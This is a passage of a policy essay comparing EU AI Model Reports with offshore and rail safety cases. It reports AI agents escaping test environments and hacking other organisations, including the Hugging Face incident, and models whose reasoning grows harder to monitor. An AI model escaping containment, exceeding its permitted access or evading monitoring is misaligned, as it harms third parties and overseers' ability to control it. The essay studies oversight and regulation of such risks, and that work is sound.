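On this view, a company can fill a Model Report with test results without explaining why they show that the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office receives the report but does not have to decide anything about it. Critics seldom make both complaints about Model Reports in particular. Much of the material on the first complaint comes from writing about AI safety cases in general, and the second follows mainly from the text of the Code.

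### Results without an argument

Suppose testers try 100 times to get a model to carry out an attack, and it never succeeds. A company could report the score and leave it there. But a model that succeeded in 3% of attempts would still have a reasonable chance of failing all 100:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The test therefore cannot rule out a success rate of about 3%, and criminals who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the company also has to consider who might try, how often, what would stop them, and how much damage one success would do. A safety case presents that reasoning as its argument, with the score as one piece of evidence.

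The reasoning can be missing even from documents that AI researchers write as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the University of York, points to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The paper does not discuss the Code, but it says that developers present their risk mitigations only implicitly in system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models.

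Their larger objection is that AI developers start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. In much of the AI work they reviewed, the argument for safety is that testers found nothing wrong with the finished model. They would want a safety case to cover earlier decisions too, such as changes to the training process that limit what a model learns about biological weapons.

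By this standard, a Model Report does only moderately well. The company may include training data filtering among the protections it describes, but it does not have to justify its early design decisions. The Code also has no equivalent of the offshore design notification.

Campos calls Model Reports "basically system cards" that companies have to give the AI Office, which seems to support the critics. But in the same talk, Campos expects Model Reports to justify the risks in more detail than companies had before. Campos says the earlier reasoning was "a bit vibes based", with a company running ten benchmarks and deciding that the results sounded good. Campos also cares more about whether a company's security measures achieve their goal than about the list of measures, and would rather hear this from an outside security expert than read the details.

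Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is more critical of the Code itself, arguing that it names the steps at which companies have to disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a company could comply while disclosing little. Martino Lena accepts that the Code requires justification in some places, including for the acceptance criteria, but says companies still have discretion over what counts as adequate justification.

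### A system card and Measure 7.2

Outsiders cannot settle this by reading Model Reports, because companies only have to publish summaries of them. System cards are the closest public substitute. Martino Lena discusses two decisions in the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes in tests of Astra's abilities. It had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal did not show whether Astra could have done the task.

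A decision like this can determine whether a model reaches a tier. Suppose a model solves 40 hacking challenges out of 100, fails 35 and refuses 25. Its score could be:

- 65%, if the company counts refusals as successes;
- 53%, if it leaves them out;
- 40%, if it counts them as failures.

If the tier starts at 50%, the model is above that threshold on two of these methods and below it on the third. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, and Martino Lena considers it defensible. The complaint is that the card presents the choice of method like any other technical detail, although it is a judgement about which kind of mistake would be worse.

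Measure 7.2 goes further and requires a Model Report to give details of the safety margins, so a company that counted refusals as part of its margin would have to explain this. The Code also addresses the problem more directly. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest protections, and enough engineering support to fix refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

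According to Martino Lena, the other decision was to release Astra even though OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI treated the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

A Model Report would have to fill in this outline of an argument. Under Measure 7.2, a company should describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and "no further loss" resembles such a condition. But the company has to be able to tell when the condition has arisen. For example, if its monitor caught 90% of the bad behaviour that testers had planted, the company would need to decide whether to reassess the model at 89% or only at 70%.

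Setting out the argument also reveals a possible weakness that a reader might miss if a system card covered alignment and monitoring in separate chapters. Developers judge a model's alignment partly by reading its reasoning. If that reasoning becomes harder to monitor, the evidence that the model is aligned may also become weaker, so developers cannot simply replace monitoring with alignment as the main safeguard.

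Because less legible reasoning can change the wider risk landscape, the company might have to mention it even in an interim report.

OpenAI may have given the AI Office a much fuller justification than it published. But a company that simply retitled its system card and submitted it as a Model Report could easily fail to meet Measure 7.2.

Martino Lena proposes a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where companies have to make such judgements. Companies would say what they had decided at each point and why, but the AI Office would not tell them what to decide. The Code already does part of this, since Measure 10.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires companies to include their reasons for choosing particular methods in the records they keep for the AI Office. But the AI Office has to ask for these records and may not know what to ask for.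 A common list would help with that and make it easier to compare companies.

### Description in offshore safety cases

Like a Model Report, an offshore safety case contains a lot of description. It must also contain an argument, but only because regulation 16 requires certain demonstrations. Measure 7.2 has the same effect on a Model Report because it requires a "detailed justification", which a list of test scores would not provide, however long it was.

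An offshore safety case has to be self-contained, whereas a Signatory can refer in its Model Report to information it has already sent the AI Office in other reports. The AI Office may therefore have to piece an argument together from several documents. Small and medium-sized companies can also give less detail, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.

A regulator's acceptance does not guarantee a good argument either. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, which the industries that invented safety cases have long worried about.

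Some people doubt that more argument would be an improvement. Feakins and colleagues discuss the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. One concern is that a company that has to argue for releasing a model may look for evidence in favour of release. If so, the full test results and random samples might be the most valuable part of a Model Report, because a sceptical reader could use them to reach a different conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

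The complaint about content is therefore a fair warning about how companies might write their Model Reports, but it does not accurately describe what the Code requires. The Code requires a safety case in the engineering sense, though a less thorough one than Feakins and colleagues would want. The AI Office is best placed to know whether companies are providing one.

### Before the release

The Code's wording gives more support to the complaint about authority. In Commitment 7, Signatories commit to "reporting to the AI Office information about their model". Each Signatory confirms its own Framework and Model Report. A model can become a safe reference model even if nobody at the AI Office has read its Model Report.

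The table compares the hypothetical AI provider that releases a model on 5 April 2027 with an offshore operator that wants to start up a new production platform on the same day.

| Date | Offshore operator | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Send the safety case by this date | Nothing due |
| 1 February 2027 | Respond to any issues the regulator raises | Notify the Commission |
| 8 March 2027 | Respond to any issues the regulator raises | Give the AI Office access to the Framework |
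| 3 April 2027 | Expect a decision by this date, which is day 180 | Nothing due |
| 5 April 2027 | Start operating, if the regulator has accepted the safety case | Release the model and provide the Model Report, or an interim report |
| 26 April 2027 | Nothing due | Provide the full Model Report, if the provider used the extension |

An offshore regulator receives the full safety argument six months before the platform starts up, whereas the AI Office may first see the company's reasons on the day the model is released to the public.

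A Signatory commits to creating the Model Report before it places the model on the market. The extension in Measure 7.7 only lets it delay giving the AI Office access to the report. A company that had not written the report by release day would therefore seem to be in breach, even if it sent a complete one two weeks later.

The deadline is also stricter than some companies' earlier practice. Campos mentions that Google released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing its system card, and that OpenAI did the same with its deep research tool.

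### Who checks the evidence

Offshore and rail companies must also let independent people examine their work. The Code's nearest equivalents are the external evaluators who test models under Appendix 3.5 and the security reviewers in Appendix 4.5. The AI company chooses these evaluators and reviewers, just as offshore and rail law lets companies choose theirs.

| | Independence | What they examine | When the company can do without them |
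|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore verifier | Independent enough of management to be objective | Safety-critical equipment, including designs and work in progress | Never, for safety-critical equipment |
| Rail assessment body | Can be in-house, under separate management | The risk assessment and its results, often by sampling | When the company decides that a change is not significant |
| External evaluator | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company | The model | When the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or a proper search finds nobody qualified |
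| Security reviewer | The same as for an external evaluator | Security measures | When the company's own expertise is adequate |

The Code is stricter than rail law about independence, because it bars an AI company's own staff from acting as its external evaluators. But the definition is difficult to apply, since an evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company might find it hard to publish negative findings about that company's models.

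The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. They generally liked it but suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. If companies came to rely on these scores, the AI Office would have some influence over who tests their models, even though it does not appoint the evaluators.

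For now, companies have most of the bargaining power. Campos says an AI company can stop working with evaluators who are too negative, which makes evaluators cautious about what they ask for. Campos expects the Code to improve this without fully solving it. Companies must explain their choice of evaluator in the Model Report, but they do not have to use any particular one. Martino Lena mentions that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. The Code would allow this if Anthropic used other qualified evaluators.

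The evaluators should have the access they need to assess the risk, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, information about its training data, and a version with few protections. The company must not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests. Campos thinks it is very valuable for governments to get the evaluators' unfiltered opinions, although confidentiality agreements can limit which reports the company attaches to the Model Report.

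An offshore operator that fails to find a verifier still cannot skip verification, but an AI company can go ahead without an external evaluator if it searched early and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. The search could be, for example, a public call open for 20 business days, or about four weeks. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it does not need the AI Office's permission to go ahead.

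The exception for security reviews is broader. The Code asks for external reviews if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the company makes the initial judgement itself.

External testing should continue after release. Under Measure 3.5, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the equivalent version with the fewest protections, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, cannot retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. The Code goes further than offshore law in one respect, because it protects evaluators who publish, while an offshore verifier reports to the company.

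An evaluator who finds that a model solves 35% of a set of hacking challenges does not have to say whether a ten-point safety margin is enough, or whether the challenges are a good guide to real attacks. The railway assessment body considers the whole risk assessment, and the offshore regulator judges the whole safety case. Under the Code, the AI Office is the only outsider able to judge the whole justification, and it is not required to read it.

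### The AI Office's powers

Defenders of the Code can reply that the AI Office does not need to accept Model Reports, because it can act against any company that writes a bad one. Under the AI Act, the Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models itself (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), and the Commission can fine providers (Article 101).

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information.

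These powers let the AI Office intervene early, without having to wait for the Model Report. In the example above, the provider notifies the Commission nine weeks before the release. The AI Office could use that time to ask for test results and, if it were worried enough, try to evaluate the model.

The AI Office's powers are also stronger than HSE's in some ways. HSE accepts a safety case without verifying the company's facts, whereas the AI Office could test a model to check the company's claims about it.

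However, an offshore operator needs the regulator's approval before it can operate, while an AI company can release a model unless the AI Office stops it. A shortage of specialists or uncertainty about a new design therefore keeps a platform from operating but lets a model's release go ahead. To stop a release, the AI Office has to find the problem, collect the evidence and be ready to defend its decision, perhaps in court, against a company that knows far more about the model.

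If a company has published a model's weights, a decision by the AI Office after release may come too late, because other people will already have copies. If the company instead runs the model on its own computers, the AI Office can order the company to withdraw it.

A Model Report is more than a voluntary disclosure, because under these powers a company that writes a poor justification risks a penalty. It is similar to a tax return. The tax office can investigate returns and penalise people for filing a false one, but people do not have to wait for approval before they spend their money.

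### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office titled its first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says they were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler found the AI Office very cooperative before enforcement began, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for reports from companies that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

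In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

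Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had described in the card for GPT-6 Astra. The Commission could use such a question to test the justification in a Model Report, because a company may be relying on monitoring to keep a risk acceptable.

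Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. When the article appeared on 6 December, the Commission was saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether such a case would succeed. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from test environments. If it does not, the AI Office may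 have little power over a model's most dangerous tests until the company brings the model to market. The missing acceptance step would then matter more, because the AI Office's powers would first clearly apply at release.

Some campaigners want the AI Office to go much further. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fine companies and remove models from the market.

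Offshore regulation also relies heavily on what companies say about themselves, so self-declaration alone does not make a Model Report a mere disclosure. But offshore operators must have a verifier test the critical equipment, while an AI company's main test results may come entirely from its own staff if it can justify not using external evaluators. The letter's examples of computing power and test results are well chosen, because computing power helps to determine which models the rules cover and test results determine which tier a model has reached.

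More direct checks may be coming. The European AI Office has invited evaluators to apply for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, and Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside AI companies. A team working alongside a company's testers could see failed experiments and disagreements that might never appear in a Model Report. It could also check whether the random samples were really random, which Campos admits is difficult to know from outside. But the team's presence would amount to acceptance only if somebody used its findings to decide whether to allow a release.

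### What acceptance in practice would look like

The AI Office could start to act more like an offshore regulator without any change to the Code. A good test would be whether companies postponed releases because the Office had not yet replied.

Suppose a company sends a draft Model Report two months before a planned release. The AI Office replies that the safety margin for cyberattacks is too small, and the company runs more tests and delays the release until the AI Office has no further objections. One such exchange would be a useful conversation, but if every large provider came to expect it, and believed that the AI Office would restrict a model released over its objections, providers would in effect need the AI Office's acceptance to release a model.

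It would also matter if the AI Office found that a company had reported its test results accurately but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable, especially if no accident had prompted the finding. Other companies would then know that a Model Report could fail because of its reasoning, as an offshore safety case can. Published guidance on what makes a justification adequate would have a similar effect if the AI Office enforced it. A fine for a hacking incident would matter less, because regulators can punish accidents without reviewing safety cases in advance.

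A company may delay its full Model Report only if it is acting in good faith, so the AI Office already has one small decision to make at the time of release. The Office could refuse the delay to a company whose earlier justifications had been poor.

Informal acceptance would have disadvantages for both AI companies and the AI Office. An offshore operator knows how much notice to give and can appeal against a refusal, but an AI company waiting for an informal reply would have no deadline to rely on and might have no formal decision to challenge. A company could also present the AI Office's silence, or a friendly meeting, as approval, so the Office would need to be at least as clear as HSE is about what its replies did not guarantee.

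## The view that a model is too unlike an installation

If the AI Office started accepting Model Reports, the justifications in them might soon go out of date. An offshore platform stays in one place and does a job its operator can describe in advance, whereas a model runs as thousands of copies inside other companies' products, and its developer may give it new tools next month. On this view, no document about a single model can do what a safety case does for a platform, so regulators should concentrate on the company.

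People who want to regulate AI companies in this way rarely mention offshore law, so part of the case comes from comparing their arguments with the offshore rules.

### Where a model begins and ends

An offshore inspector can see which pipes and valves belong to a platform, but what counts as a "model" in the Code depends on the context. When a company assesses risk, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few protections. When the company compares one model with another, the word refers to a single version.

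Even the broad definition can leave out some of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call models a "leaky abstraction" for the risks of developing advanced AI. They imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological threats and a much weaker model trained on some dangerous data. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they could be very dangerous.

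A model's capabilities also depend on how people run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that gave better answers when it had more computing time before responding. A company could make such a model more capable after the assessment without retraining it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", and that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model.

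The Code partly allows for this. Samwald and colleagues write that an assessment should include the software people may build the model into and the computing power available to run it, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The Code lists tools, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. In the Model Report, the company must explain its assumptions about how others will use the model.

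Those assumptions may be little better than guesses. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that one company can provide an AI system and another the model inside it. Unlike a platform operator, which knows what is on its platform, a model provider may know little about its customers' products.

### Users and attackers

Most equipment failures offshore are unintentional, whereas people who want to misuse a model look for gaps in its protections and can tell each other what they find.

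Suppose 1,000 people try to get past a model's safeguards, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way. If they keep their methods to themselves, one of them will succeed on average. If anyone who succeeds publishes a method that works for everybody, the expected number of successes is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 632.

A company that treated each attempt like a random valve failure would badly underestimate the risk. After discovering the method, the company could block it only if it still controlled access to the model.

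Legitimate users can change the risk too. In a trusted-access programme, a vetted biologist might get a version that answers questions the public version refuses. GovAI warns that such programmes may materially change a model's biological risk profile, and lists evaluating them among its five priorities. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found several cases of companies releasing models this way to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

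One model may therefore need two arguments. The company might rely on the model refusing dangerous requests for the public version, but it would have to rely on vetting and monitoring users for the biologists' version.

### The Hugging Face incident

The objection is harder to answer when a model causes harm before its developer has released it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models with fewer safeguards than it uses for released models. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face.

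Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

At least two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes as OpenAI's latest publicly available model. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI calls this model "pre-release" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but says in its August account that it never intended to release the model. The distinction matters because a model that stays in research may never need a Model Report.

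If OpenAI has taken on the safety chapter, as seems very likely, the Code applied to the two models as follows:

| Part of the Code | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Applied during development and internal use | Applied before and after release |
| Model Report | Not due, unless OpenAI placed the model on the EU market | Due when OpenAI placed the model on the EU market |
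| Model Report update | Not due without a Model Report | Due if the incident materially undermined the justification |
| Serious incident report | Due | Due |

The Framework has to account for the models a company is developing and using, as well as those it sells. Under Measure 4.2, OpenAI should have continued developing and using the research model only if it had judged the risks acceptable. The Code's security commitment also applied. Its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models, so a company has to consider whether its own models might attack it.

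It is debatable whether GPT-5.6 Sol's Model Report needed an update. OpenAI could argue that the public version had stronger safeguards, so the reasons for releasing it still held. But a company's risk assessment generally also has to cover versions with few safeguards.

The research model might also fall under an existing Model Report. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and a Model Report must describe the versions the company uses as well as those it sells. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves open whether they came from the same run. If they did, GPT-5.6 Sol's Model Report might have had to describe both.

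The duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, including before release. A company must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. It then had to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

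*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act and says that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August.

A Model Report for the research model might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing. Likewise, on Piper Alpha, the night shift did not know what the day shift had done. A safety management system should get warnings to the people who need them. Under the Code, this task falls under the Framework and the commitments on responsibilities and incident reporting.

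### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

A Signatory promises to manage risks during development, but the Commission's power to punish it comes from the AI Act, which may not cover all of that work. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

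Apollo Research argues that this exclusion ends when a company deploys an AI system, even if only its own staff use it. One objection is that the Act treats putting a system into service differently from putting a model into service. Apollo Research replies that companies usually build their models into systems before using them internally, and that under Recital 97 of the Act, a model built into a system in this way counts as placed on the market.

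*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. Andrš considers this especially important if AI systems start to create new versions of themselves, since much of that work would happen inside AI companies. A company might then keep its most capable model for research and write Model Reports only for weaker ones.

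These arguments are weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing the research model rather than using it. However, Article 2(8) excludes only testing done before a model reaches the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The Act might therefore have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable, and an incident involving only unreleased models would be an obvious example.

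METR suggests a partial remedy in its template, which also draws on a Californian law. The template includes a section on reports about the risks of internal use. A company that adopted this section would have to explain an internal model's risks without waiting for a release.

### Regulating the company

In a paper written before Ball joined the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating the developer rather than the model. In their example, the rules would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They expect the list of such companies to change much more slowly than the models do.

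They particularly criticise thresholds based on training computation, such as the one in the AI Act. Their main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in September 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

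They also think it will be difficult to say what counts as a new model, because developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. They would instead have each company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it finds in the models it is training, storing or deploying. A company might also have to report any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or create a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it calls the result a new model. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's research model even if OpenAI never meant to release it.

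Some of the risks they describe have little to do with any particular model. A company might fail to protect a powerful new training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to check its decisions. Neither would necessarily make an existing Model Report wrong.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take their precedents from finance and insurance. They point out that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually does not become more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it. They conclude that regulation should focus on the company when a product's safety continues to depend on what the company does.

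This is a good reason to regulate the company, but a weaker reason not to require a safety case for each product. An offshore platform is more like the bank than the drug, because it can become dangerous as soon as its operator stops testing the emergency valves. Offshore law still requires a safety case for each platform.

Rail certification is a closer precedent for company-based regulation, because ORR certifies train operators on the basis of their safety management systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes certifying AI developers, through private bodies that the government would authorise and supervise. Participation would be voluntary, whereas a train operator cannot run trains on the main line without its certificate. Developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of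 their models.

A certified railway company still has to assess each significant change, so the rail precedent does not support replacing Model Reports with a certificate. If AI regulation followed the rail approach, the AI Office would accept each company's Framework, but the company would still have to justify its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some requirements about models, but as part of broader rules for the company. They also discuss a possible intermediate step, in which training a large enough model brings a company under rules that cover its other risky activities. The Code is already fairly close to this. A company usually comes within its scope because of the amount of computation used to train a model, and it must then have a Framework, clear responsibilities and a healthy risk culture.

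They acknowledge that rules for the biggest companies would miss some dangers. If smaller developers could build models that helped people make biological weapons, a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover those developers. A regulator would then need some way to deal with dangerous models regardless of who made them.

### Rigs, partners and operating limits

Mobile drilling rigs are a counterexample to the claim that a safety case needs a fixed site. A rig's owner can use one accepted safety case at many locations and with different partners, as long as the rig stays within the limits set in the case.

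A Model Report could include similar limits. The company might justify a model's release on the assumption that no more than 100 copies would work together, that each would have limited computing time, and that none could run commands on outside computers. If a customer wanted to use 1,000 copies together, the company would have to reassess the risk before agreeing. The Code does not require limits in this form, but a company could use them to meet its duty to state when its justification would no longer hold.

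Listing everything the model could do within those limits would be harder. A rig's owner must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform, and drilling companies have long experience of those hazards. A general-purpose model may have abilities its developer has not discovered. The Code therefore requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, although this cannot guarantee a complete list.

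Limits also work only if someone can enforce them. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict the number of copies, but if it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can ignore the restriction. Measure 5.1 requires protections that suit how the company releases the model and can withstand attempts to remove them by retraining. A company that publishes the weights would have to show that the risks were acceptable without relying on limits it could not enforce.

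When a rig works beside a platform, the companies use a bridging document to agree on how their management systems will fit together. An AI provider and a pharmaceutical company could also write one for a trusted-access programme. They might agree on who checks the researchers' identities, who reviews suspicious conversations, who can cut off access at night, and who tells the AI Office if something goes wrong.

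The Code already includes parts of this. It encourages Signatories to cooperate with companies that use or modify a model, which may include agreements to share information about risks. A Signatory must also help these companies report serious incidents, for example by telling them about any direct reporting channels. But the companies do not have to approve a joint plan. GovAI finds that outsiders can see little of how providers monitor and respond to signs of biological risk, and a written plan would give the AI Office something to examine.

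A provider with a million business customers could not negotiate a separate document with each. It could negotiate them with the few customers that had the most dangerous kinds of access and use standard terms for the rest.

### Giving a released model a new tool

Suppose a company has released a model that writes software but cannot operate other computers. On 1 June 2027, the company wants to add a tool that lets the model log in to customers' servers and run commands. On the same day, an offshore operator wants to start using an additional gas compressor on its platform.

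The AI company says in its Framework that it will run light tests before adding a tool. With the new tool, the model's score on a set of hacking challenges rises from 35% to 44%. To leave a safety margin, the company treats any score above 40% as reaching its cyber tier, so its original justification no longer holds. Before adding the tool, the company must complete a full risk assessment, introduce the protections for that tier and update the Model Report.

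The offshore operator has to decide whether the compressor is likely to change the basis on which the regulator accepted the safety case. If the compressor raises the pressure and the amount of gas on board, it probably will. In that case, the operator must revise the safety case and have the verifier examine any safety-critical equipment.

| | New tool under the Code | New compressor under offshore law |
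|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the change is material | The AI company | The operator |
| What the company must prepare before the change | Full risk assessment and updated Model Report | Revised safety case |
| When the regulator must receive it | By 7 June, if the company confirms the update on 31 May, or by 28 June with the extension | By 1 March |
| Whether the company must wait for acceptance | No | Yes |

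The Code therefore reasonably addresses the complaint that a justification stops being valid whenever a developer changes its model. The developer has to do the new assessment first, much as it would for a new release.

The Code deals less well with changes that other people make. If a customer builds the same tool and connects it to the model, the provider has not deliberately changed anything. The provider may still have to update the Model Report, but only within a reasonable time after learning about the tool. The model could gain the same new abilities either way, but if the customer adds the tool, people might use those abilities for months before the provider assesses them.

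Small changes can also add up. If four tools each raised the model's score by two percentage points, the score would rise from 35% to 43%, yet the company might consider each tool too minor to justify an update. Rail law requires companies to consider recent changes together. The Code's nearest equivalent is the six-monthly update for a company's most capable models, so the company might not report the combined effect for several months.

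Offshore notice periods would be difficult to apply to AI in their current form. A company that made eight material changes a year, each with a three-month wait, would have an average of two under review. The AI Office might still be assessing one tool when the company wanted to add another that worked with it. The offshore rules for wells, which normally let work start after 21 days' notice unless the regulator objects, would be easier to adapt.

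## How the two tiers have performed in practice

British offshore and rail companies have written safety cases and documented their management systems for decades, and inspectors have often checked whether those documents match what happens in practice. AI companies have worked under the Code for a much shorter time, and most of the public evidence about their Frameworks comes from the safety policies they publish.

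### What inspectors found behind accepted safety cases

By 2004, offshore installations had needed accepted safety cases for more than eight years, but HSE was still worried about their condition. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance. Much of the equipment was at or past the end of its intended life, and two workers had died in 2002 as a direct result of its failure. In *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, describes how HSE responded with Key Programme 3 (KP3), an inspection campaign that ran until 2007.

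The inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 duty holders. These were 40% of the platforms in British waters, according to the trade site Offshore Technology. The inspectors focused on how companies maintained safety-critical equipment such as emergency valves and fire-fighting systems.

HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains the scoring. Teams of three inspectors, two of them specialists, worked through standard questions onshore and offshore. They scored each topic green if the company complied, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and red for a major failing. A committee then read the inspection reports and gave each platform one colour per topic. This let HSE compare platforms directly, which would be difficult with safety cases written by different companies in different years.

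*Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (SHP, 2009) reports that the plant was in poor physical condition at more than half the sites. Inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about 14 years of work for one technician working 1,800 hours a year. Mobile rigs did better than other installations overall, but inspectors still had serious concerns about their water deluge systems and about the doors and ventilation of the refuges where people would shelter from a fire. Powell points out that these had all been key issues on Piper Alpha.

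Some of the failings were in the companies' management systems. Companies often used the same performance standard on all their platforms, even though the equipment differed, and many standards were too vague to measure performance against. For example, a manager onshore cannot tell whether a valve has passed if the standard requires only that it close reliably, but could if the standard set a maximum closing time.

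Powell also found that management systems often worked much better on one of a company's installations than on another. This is a good reason to examine each installation as well as the company, because a regulator that judged a company by its best platform would have been wrong about the others.

Many companies claimed in their safety cases that their management was better than average because they were continuously improving it, but few had a formal structure for doing so. Their audits were often designed only to check that staff followed procedures, so they would not reveal that a procedure was bad if everybody followed it.

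The industry's trade body accepted much of this. *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators* (Lauder, 2012) calls KP3 a wake-up call for both the industry and the regulator, because it revealed shortcomings that had gone undetected despite the robust regulations. The verifiers, auditors and inspectors who had been working on these platforms throughout had also missed them.

KP3 cannot show that safety cases were useless, because HSE had no comparable group of platforms without them. The platforms might have been in a worse state if companies had never had to identify their safety-critical equipment. The programme was also mainly about maintenance, so it provides little evidence on whether the engineering calculations in the safety cases were right.

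In July 2008, on the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, the government asked HSE to review the industry's progress. HSE's *Key programme final reports* notes that trade unions and industry associations contributed. By 2009, according to SHP, companies had made good progress on the condition of their plant but needed to do more to maintain it.

### Oil and gas leaks since the 1990s

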